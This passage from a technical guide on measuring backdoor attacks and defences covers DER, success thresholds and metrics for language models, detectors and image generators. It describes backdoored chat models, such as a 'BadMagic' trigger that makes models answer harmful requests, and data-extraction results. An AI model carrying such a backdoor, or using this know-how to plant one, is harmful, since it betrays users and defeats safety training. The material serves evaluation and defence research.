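| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | Fine-pruning | 91.74% | 0.04% | 44.54% | 55.42% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 92.61% | 0.76% | 90.87% | 8.37% |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | Fine-pruning | 53.84% | 3.94% | 2.38% | 93.68% |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | Neural Cleanse | 53.33% | 0.23% | 51.63% | 48.14% |

The two defences score almost equally well on clean accuracy and ASR against each attack. But after fine-pruning, the model still misclassified about 98% of the warped Tiny ImageNet images. The defence had turned a targeted attack into an untargeted one, which would work almost as well for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised.

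Recovered accuracy should be compared with clean accuracy. After Neural Cleanse, the model recognised 51.63% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images, close to its 53.33% on clean ones. This comparison can still be unfair to a defence if the trigger makes the image hard to recognise. Against SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the image, the highest recovered accuracy among the seven defences that Wei and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was 64.20%, although that defence had a clean accuracy of 90.02%. The defences may have failed to remove all of the trigger's effect, or the pattern may confuse a clean network too. Measuring the reference clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images would separate the two explanations.

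Wu and colleagues suggest judging how well a defence recovers the true labels by the gap between 100% and the sum of ASR and recovered accuracy, where a smaller gap is better. This works only when the ASR is already low. The undefended model in the blended attack of Wei and colleagues had an ASR of 99.92% and a recovered accuracy of 0.08%, so its gap was zero even though it recovered almost no true labels. Reporting recovered accuracy itself is safer.

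### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Zhu and colleagues introduced the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) to combine the four numbers into one. If $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ is the fall in ASR and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, then

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

The score is 1 if the ASR falls from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy, and 0 if clean accuracy falls from 100% to 0% while the ASR stays the same. Suppose a backdoored model starts with a clean accuracy of 93% and an ASR of 97%. One defence leaves it with a clean accuracy of 91% and an ASR of 5%, and another with 83% and 1%.

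$$\frac{0.92 - 0.02 + 1}{2} = 0.95 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.96 - 0.10 + 1}{2} = 0.93$$

The scores differ by only 0.02, even though the second defence raises the model's error rate on ordinary inputs from 7% to 17%. Several choices in the formula affect how to read such scores.

The DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, a point of clean accuracy affects 999 times as many inputs as a point of ASR, so equal weights are right only if a successful attack does about 999 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may be reasonable for a door lock, but not for software that sorts holiday photographs. In the table for the blended trigger, ABL has a DER of 89.24% even though it nearly quadruples the error rate on clean images. The DER also changes little when a defence damages a single class. In Song and colleagues' study,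 one defence lowered accuracy on one CIFAR-100 class by 52 points, which would reduce its DER by less than one percentage point.

A defence that leaves the model unchanged has a DER of 0.5. Neural Cleanse returns the model unchanged if it finds no sign of a backdoor, so it often scores exactly 50.00% in tables of DER. Its average over Zhu and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 attacks is 64.49%, which is only 29% of the way from no effect (50%) to a perfect score (100%). At a poison rate of 0.1%, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an average DER of 0.63 for its best method for checking inputs one at a time, against 0.59 for the strongest earlier defence. Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives the average fall in ASR minus the average fall in accuracy, which is 26 points for the new method and 18 for the earlier one.

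The DER formula treats a rise in either metric as no change. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that such rises are rare, but defences commonly raise clean accuracy when the attack itself has lowered it. Against the clean-label attack that left the model at 84.55% clean accuracy, six of the nine defences they compared raised it. FT-SAM ended at 90.72% with an ASR of 3.52%, and ANP, a pruning method, ended at 82.55% with an ASR of 0.18%. ANP has the higher DER (98.88% against 98.21%), though its model is eight points less accurate. If the formula counted the rise in accuracy, FT-SAM would score 101% and rank above ANP.

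The ASR cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the highest possible DER is $(1 + \mathrm{ASR}_{before})/2$. For an attack that starts at an ASR of 30%, even a perfect defence scores only 0.65. The all-to-all attacks in Zhu and colleagues' study have a lower maximum DER than all-to-one attacks with the same trigger because their starting ASR is lower.

| Attack and dataset | ASR before | Highest possible DER | Best DER of any defence | ASR after that defence |
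|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 96.9% | 96.45% | 0.84% |
| All-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 74.42% | 87.2% | 86.69% | 1.03% |
| All-to-one, Tiny ImageNet | 99.90% | 99.95% | 99.45% | 0.44% |
| All-to-all, Tiny ImageNet | 27.81% | 63.9% | 60.99% | 2.09% |

The best defence against all-to-all attacks on Tiny ImageNet cut the ASR to 2.09% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.75 points, though a reader who saw only the DER column might conclude that no defence works. Wei and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a WaNet attack on a VGG19 network had an ASR of 3.96% before any defence. Every defence had a DER between 50.00% and 51.35% against this attack, and the paper's averages include those scores. An evaluator should leave out attacks that never worked, or report the starting ASR beside each score.

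A DER is also only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Zhu and colleagues report a DER of 96.06% for plain fine-tuning against the SIG attack in one table and 93.98% in another, although the repaired model has the same accuracy and ASR in both. The tables have different starting values, and those for several attacks appear to have shifted by one column in the second table.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls the score the "Defense Efficacy Rate" and prints the formula with the two metrics swapped. That version gives −0.95 for the worked example, but the paper states a range of 0 to 1 and reports scores above 98%. The swap is probably a misprint, which a reader can check if the paper also reports the four numbers used in the formula.

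A single score makes it more tempting to tune a defence on the test results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* sets its detector's threshold to the value with the highest DER. A real defender could not do this, because computing the DER requires triggered inputs. In BackdoorBench, ANP by default chooses its pruning threshold using the test set. Wei and colleagues fixed it at 0.4 to make the comparison fairer, though they chose 0.4 because it gave better results than the recommended 0.2. In a fair comparison, each defence sets such thresholds on separate data, without using the trigger.

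### Thresholds for success

Many papers simplify the comparison further by calling a defence successful if the ASR falls below a fixed level. In their study of attacks with several target classes, Wang and colleagues test six defences on CIFAR-10 and print ASRs below 20% in bold. Every defence reduced the ASR from 97.4% to about 12% or less when the attack had one target class, but many failed when it had several. One defence, V&B, left an average ASR of 4.6% with two target classes and 58.9% with five.

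The contrast is large enough that no reasonable threshold would change the conclusion, but the 20% threshold has weaknesses. The table gives no clean accuracy, so a model that has become useless on clean images could still get a bold entry. A program that always answers "cat" has an ASR of 10% under the cyclic all-to-all mapping, because "cat" is the attacker's label for one class in ten. An ASR just under 20% may also leave the user at risk. If an attacker can try five different images, each with an independent 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 67% of the time. A better threshold is the baseline success rate, measured on an honestly trained model, since no repair can be expected to make a model more resistant to the trigger than that.

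Tajalli and colleagues tested how much an ASR threshold affects comparisons of attacks' stealth. They measured stealth by the traces an attack leaves in the input images, in the network's internal representations of them and in its weights. A failed attack may leave few traces because the model never learned the backdoor. They therefore ranked the attacks on all 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poison rate, then again after removing the 15 with an ASR below 60%, and again after removing the 25 with an ASR below 80%. For each kind of trace, the same attack left the least in all three rankings. At the 80% threshold, however, two of the three top-ranked attacks had only one combination left, so their ranking there rests on less evidence.

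They conclude that low-ASR results should stay in the analysis as a separate group, and that a paper should not present a failed attack as stealthy without disclosing that it failed. They are similarly cautious about defences, because an attack with a low starting ASR can look easy to remove. When they tested whether the traces predict which attacks survive a defence, they first used regression to remove the effects of the dataset and the starting ASR. This method uses every result and needs no cut-off.

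They also advise against settling on one overall score, since attackers could optimise against it. Their advice concerns measures of stealth, but it also applies to the DER. A defence could raise its DER by cutting the ASR from 3% to zero while sending every triggered image to a random wrong class, and only recovered accuracy would reveal the misclassification.

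## Adapting the two metrics to language models and other outputs

An evaluator can score a classifier by comparing labels. But a language model writes text, an object detector draws any number of labelled boxes, and an image generator produces a picture. For these outputs, the evaluator needs a rule or a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded, and a substitute for accuracy where no single answer is correct.

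### Matching a fixed text

The two metrics are easiest to adapt when the attacker wants the model to write the same words every time. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* counts an attack as successful only if the output for a triggered input exactly matches the attacker's target, and counts an answer to a clean input as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer. Exact matching suits tasks such as naming the topic of a news story, where the model only has to write a label.

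Both metrics depend on the rule used to match the model's output to the expected answer. If the target is "negative" and the model writes "This review is negative", strict equality counts the attack as a failure, while a search for the word counts it as a success. The search would also accept "not negative". A strict rule can lower clean accuracy for a model that gives the right answer in different words, so the evaluator should use the same rule for both metrics and for the reference clean model.

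Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. If a triggered prompt produces the target 20% of the time, an attacker who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. A write-up has to state whether its attack success rate is for one attempt or several.

### Counting refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a backdoor can make a model comply when the trigger is present. A harmful answer has no fixed wording, so measuring the attack requires a rule for what counts as success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* uses the simplest rule, which counts any answer to a triggered harmful request as a success unless it is a refusal. Its experiment follows the setup of BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks on generative language models with more than 200 experimental settings. The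 trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic", inserted at a random place in the request. In the training data, 400 harmful requests with the trigger have harmful answers, and 400 harmful requests without it have refusals.

"Clean accuracy" here is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when the trigger is absent. Subtracting it from 100% gives the success rate without the trigger, which the last two columns of the table use.

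| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Success rate without the trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 74.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 84.2% | 15.8% | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 68.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 |

The attack had its highest ASR on GPT-2 and its lowest on TinyLlama. But the backdoored GPT-2 also answered about one in five harmful requests without the trigger, so anyone who tried a few would notice the problem. The trigger raised the success rate most on TinyLlama, which refused almost all harmful requests without it. Dividing this increase by the share of requests that the model refuses without the trigger puts GPT-2 ahead again (93.9% against 85.5%), because the trigger overturns nearly all of its refusals. Readers need the success rates with and without the trigger to make these comparisons.

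Small test sets make such comparisons less reliable. The requests came from AdvBench, which has 520, so training on 400 left at most 120 for testing. The standard error of an 89% rate on 120 requests is 2.9 points. The 3.8-point gap in ASR between LLaMA2 and TinyLlama is therefore weak evidence for the suggestion in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that larger models learn the backdoor better.

GPT-2 fine-tuned on the 400 refusals alone is a fairer reference clean model than the original GPT-2. OpenAI released the original without training it to refuse anything, so it would "succeed" on most harmful requests under this rule. The fine-tuned reference should be tested on the same triggered requests.

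### Why a refusal rate says little about usefulness

Under these definitions, a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has a clean accuracy of 100% and an ASR of 0%. These are perfect scores for a defence, although the model is useless. A model that writes random characters never refuses, so its ASR is 100%.

The defence in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* shows how a loss of ability could go unnoticed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal signals into many separate features, and resets the suspicious features to their values in the original pre-trained model. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a clean-label attack whose trigger is a writing style. The paper fine-tuned a separate model for each task.

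| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy of unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.8% | 8.8% | 92.9% | 89.4% |
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 2.3% | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| Harmful requests | 100% | 15.3% | 100% | 99.8% |

Clean accuracy is 3.5 to 4.1 points below the unpoisoned model's on the two classification tasks, but only 0.2 points below on harmful requests, where the correct behaviour is presumably always to refuse. The defence may not have damaged the third model, but a refusal rate could not have shown damage if it had. An evaluator should also test harmless requests and compare the quality of the model's answers with the reference clean model's. Some of these requests should contain the trigger, to show whether the trigger makes the model comply or just makes it incoherent.

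The undefended ASR for harmful requests is also unclear. For a dirty-label attack on Llama with a phrase as the trigger, it is 64.5% in the table for the paper's own defence and 98.2% in the table for earlier defences. The tables for earlier defences have identical undefended figures for all three language models tested, so one model's values were probably copied to the others. The earlier defence BEEAR left an ASR of 18.7%, a reduction of either 46 or 80 points depending on which undefended figure is used.

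### Near-trigger accuracy

In their experiments on switching from English to German, Souly and colleagues use a third number alongside ASR and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger for which the model does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts with a phrase that resembles the trigger but differs from it. If $Q$ is the set of near-trigger prompts, then

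$$\mathrm{NTA} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}[\text{the model does not switch language on } q]$$

Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage of prompts containing something close to the trigger that don't activate the backdoor. Suppose a model switches to German on 190 of 200 triggered prompts, 2 of 200 ordinary prompts and 80 of 200 near-trigger prompts. Its ASR is 95%, its clean accuracy is 99% and its near-trigger accuracy is 60%. By the first two metrics, the backdoor looks nearly perfect, but a user who happens to type something close to the trigger has a 40% chance of activating it.

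A backdoor that never activates has a near-trigger accuracy of 100%, so the number means little without the ASR. Near-trigger accuracy also depends on how close the near-triggers are to the trigger. A phrase that differs by one word is a harder test than one that shares only the trigger's length, and an average over both kinds can hide failures on the close ones. Clean accuracy in this sense checks only the language of the answer, so a model that replied to every ordinary prompt with English nonsense would score 100%.

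### Keyword rules and model judges

An evaluator can detect refusals by searching each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot assist". This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misclassifies some answers. It counts an answer that begins "I'm sorry you're having trouble, here are the steps" as a refusal, and it counts unusually worded refusals, empty answers and off-topic answers as successes.

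Alternatively, another language model can read the request and the answer and judge whether the answer does what the attacker wanted. Such a judge can detect an unusual refusal, but it may accept an answer that sounds helpful but contains nothing usable. Its verdicts can also change when its instructions change or its developer updates it, so a write-up should give the exact model version and instructions.

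*On the Privacy of LLMs* also reports an experiment on extracting personal data from language models that had no backdoor. In 5,000 attempts per run, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings in the format of an email address, but only 27 matched addresses that the researchers had found in its training data. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 matched. The verified counts are lower bounds because the researchers checked only one part of the training data, but a rule that counted every string in the right format would have overstated the known leaks about sixtyfold. Measuring the success of a backdoor meant to leak private data requires the same check against the training data.

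An evaluator can check how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same outputs with both the keyword rule and the judge. Suppose that, out of 200 outputs, the keyword rule counts 150 successes and the judge counts 110, with 100 outputs counted as successes by both. The rates are 75% and 55%, a difference of 20 points, but the two methods give different results on 60 outputs, or 30%. Reading those 60 by hand shows which method is wrong and why. Some of the other 140 need reading too, because both methods can make the same mistake.

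### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the outputs, the evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the ASR for them. Let $s$ be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If the true ASR is $p$, the judge will report

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

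and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With an observed ASR of 0.40, a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.90, the corrected ASR is $0.30/0.80 = 0.375$. The correction is small here because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, but it is larger at the extremes. With the same judge, an attack that always worked would have an observed ASR of 90%, and one that never worked would have 10%. The observed ASR would therefore still be 10% after a defence had completely removed a backdoor.

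Subtracting the success rate without the trigger corrects only part of the judge's error. Suppose the observed rate is 0.40 with the trigger and 0.12 without it. The false positives cancel in the subtraction, but the result, 0.28, is still the true difference multiplied by $s - f$. The corrected rates are 0.375 and 0.025, which differ by 0.35.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because $s$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. If the evaluator measures $q$ on $n$ outputs, $s$ on $n_s$ real successes and $f$ on $n_f$ real failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

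$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_s} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_f}}$$

In the example, with 200 outputs and 100 human-labelled examples of each kind, the standard error of the corrected rate is 5.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the uncorrected rate. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 27% to 48%. If the judge is barely better than chance, $s - f$ is close to zero and the corrected rate is too uncertain to use.

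The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the outputs being scored as on the labelled sample. A judge tuned on fluent answers may do worse on garbled text from a damaged model. The labelled sample should therefore include outputs from each condition the evaluator compares, such as with and without the trigger, or before and after a defence. The corrected rate can also be negative, for example when the observed rate is 0.08 and $f$ is 0.10. The true rate is then probably near zero, and the evaluator should report the interval.

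### Text models released before their task is known

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a general-purpose text model and publish the model for others to fine-tune on their own tasks. The attacker does not know those tasks, so he cannot choose a target label in advance. He plants several triggers and later finds out which label each one produces.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested two published models of this kind, NeuBA and POR, with OpenBackdoor, their toolkit for attacks and defences on text. They fine-tuned each model on clean data and fed it each trigger to see which label it predicted. They treated that label as the trigger's target, then averaged the ASR over all triggers that led to the label they were testing.

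| Task | NeuBA, ASR | NeuBA, clean accuracy | POR, ASR | POR, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 73.40% | 90.90% | 68.95% | 90.42% |
| Hate speech (HSOL) | 79.81% | 95.32% | 11.21% | 95.37% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 2.05% | 93.84% | 1.26% | 93.91% |
| Spam (Lingspam) | 0.98% | 99.17% | 0.24% | 99.38% |

Cui and colleagues note that their NeuBA figures differ from those in the original paper, which used the best-performing triggers. The difference can be large. Three triggers with ASRs of 99%, 80% and 41% average 73%, about the level of NeuBA on film reviews, but the best alone gives 99%. An attacker who cannot test the victim's fine-tuned model does not know which trigger is best, so the average is the ASR he can expect. If he can test it, the best trigger is the right one to report, provided he picks it on one set of inputs and the evaluator measures its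 ASR on another.

Another weakness of this method is that it assigns a "target" even to a trigger that does nothing, because a classifier gives every input some label. A pre-trained model without a backdoor, fine-tuned in the same way and tested with the same triggers, provides the baseline.

The write-up also has to state whether the evaluator measured the ASR before or after any further training. Cui and colleagues took models that attackers had fine-tuned for one task and trained them further on clean data from a related task, as a user might. The RIPPLES attack had an ASR of 100% on the hate-speech dataset HSOL, and the ASR stayed at 100% after further training on OffensEval, another set of offensive posts. When the attacker used OffensEval and the user then trained on HSOL, the ASR fell to 3.86%. Clean accuracy was 84.87% in the first case and 94.85% in the second, in line with the other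 attacks on each dataset, so it did not show whether the backdoor had survived.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The usual substitute for accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more objects but produces more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. mAP<sub>50</sub> requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP<sub>50:95</sub> averages the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

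*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions to measure detection on clean images from MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes no pixels, only the labels in the 1,779 training images (1.5%) that already contain such a scene. In a misclassification attack, the attacker wants the detector to label the person a "stop sign". In a disappearance attack, the attacker wants it to draw no box around the person.

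These goals need separate success rates because they fail in different ways. A detector may draw two boxes around the same person, one labelled "person" and one "stop sign", and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a success. For disappearance, the main difficulty is the baseline, because the test videos show people up to 17 metres away in varying light, and a clean detector will miss some of them too. The evaluator should run the clean detector on the same frames and compare the miss rates.

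A trigger that occurs naturally can also contaminate the clean test. If the 5,000 validation images include the umbrella scene as often as the training images, about 75 of them contain the trigger. The backdoored detector would get the people in these images wrong by design, which would lower its mAP. An evaluator should remove these images before measuring clean performance or report them separately. Like clean accuracy, mAP can hide a loss in one class. MS-COCO has 80 classes, so a 40-point drop in average precision on people would lower mAP by only half a point.

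Zhao and colleagues report ASRs above 98% for both attacks in six videos where the trigger is always present, and above 95% in three where the person and umbrella move in and out of the triggering position. The second group lets them measure a false trigger rate, the share of non-triggering cases in which the attack happens anyway. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames at 60 frames per second, or less than five minutes of footage. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a standard error based on the number of frames would be far too small. Reporting the rate for each video would show how much it varies between videos.

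### Scene graphs

A scene-graph model describes a picture as a list of triplets, such as "man, riding, horse". Human annotators record only some of the relations in an image, so researchers usually score these models by recall. Recall@K is the share of annotated triplets that appear among the model's K highest-ranked predictions.

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack relations that have a car as their object. The attack aims to make the model describe every such relation as "in front of" when a green patch is present. Their ASR@K is the share of these relations, averaged over images, for which the attacker's triplet is among the top K. Benign Recall@K is ordinary recall on images without the patch. The table gives their results for one model, OvSGTR, in a version that can also predict relation types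 absent from its training data.

| | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign recall, clean model | 12.5% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Benign recall, backdoored model | 11.9% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| ASR@K | 27.1% | 46.7% | 59.0% |

The same backdoor has an ASR of 27% or 59% depending on K, so results from two papers are comparable only if they use the same K. An ASR@K of 59% is also not comparable with an ASR of 59% for a classifier, because the model must find and name both objects before the relation can count. Evaluators need other controls as well. For another model, trained on poisoned data alone, the ASR@100 was 21.4%, but the corresponding false activation recall was nearly as high, at 21.2%.

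Chang and colleagues also measure recall separately for the attacked relations on clean images, since overall recall can understate the damage to them. They trained another version of OvSGTR, limited to the relation types in its training data, on poisoned data without their additional techniques. Its overall recall at K = 20 fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, but its recall on relations with cars fell from 26.8% to 13.7%.

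Their ASR formula includes relations that really are "in front of" a car, which is the scene-graph equivalent of leaving target-class inputs in the test set. This makes little difference here because the clean models' ASR@100 was at most 0.7%, but it could matter for a more common relation such as "on".

### Image generators

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. An attacker can train it to produce one fixed picture whenever the starting noise contains a trigger pattern, and ordinary pictures otherwise. Neither kind of output has a label.

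Clean accuracy gives way to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones. A separate image network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for both sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

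where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. A lower FID is better. It depends on the number of pictures, so the backdoored model and the reference clean model must generate the same number.

For the attack, the evaluator can measure the mean squared error (MSE) between each triggered output and the attacker's picture. The average MSE may not show how often the attack works. If 90% of outputs match the picture exactly and 10% are unrelated pictures with an MSE of 0.2, the average is 0.02. An attack that always produces a slightly blurred copy of the picture could have the same average. The evaluator can instead report the share of outputs below a fixed MSE, which is a success rate. To set this limit, the evaluator can run the clean model on the triggered noise and choose a value that almost none of its pictures fall below.

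### Testing an adapted pair before using it

An evaluator can check a new pair of metrics on systems whose scores should be obvious:

- The reference clean model should have a low success rate on triggered inputs and its usual clean score. If its success rate is high, the rule is counting something other than the backdoor.
- A system that always gives the attacker's output should have a success rate of 100% and a poor clean score.
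- A system that always refuses, returns nothing or draws no boxes should also have a poor clean score. Clean accuracy based only on refusals of harmful requests fails this test.
- A system that produces random output should do badly on at least one of the two metrics, and preferably on both.

The adapted metrics should also keep the features that make ASR and clean accuracy easy to interpret for a classifier. Each metric needs a stated set of eligible inputs and a scoring rule that stays the same when the evaluator changes the model or removes the trigger. If a metric is a distance or a ranking score, evaluators should also report the reference clean model's value, because an FID of 12 or a recall of 19% means little alone.
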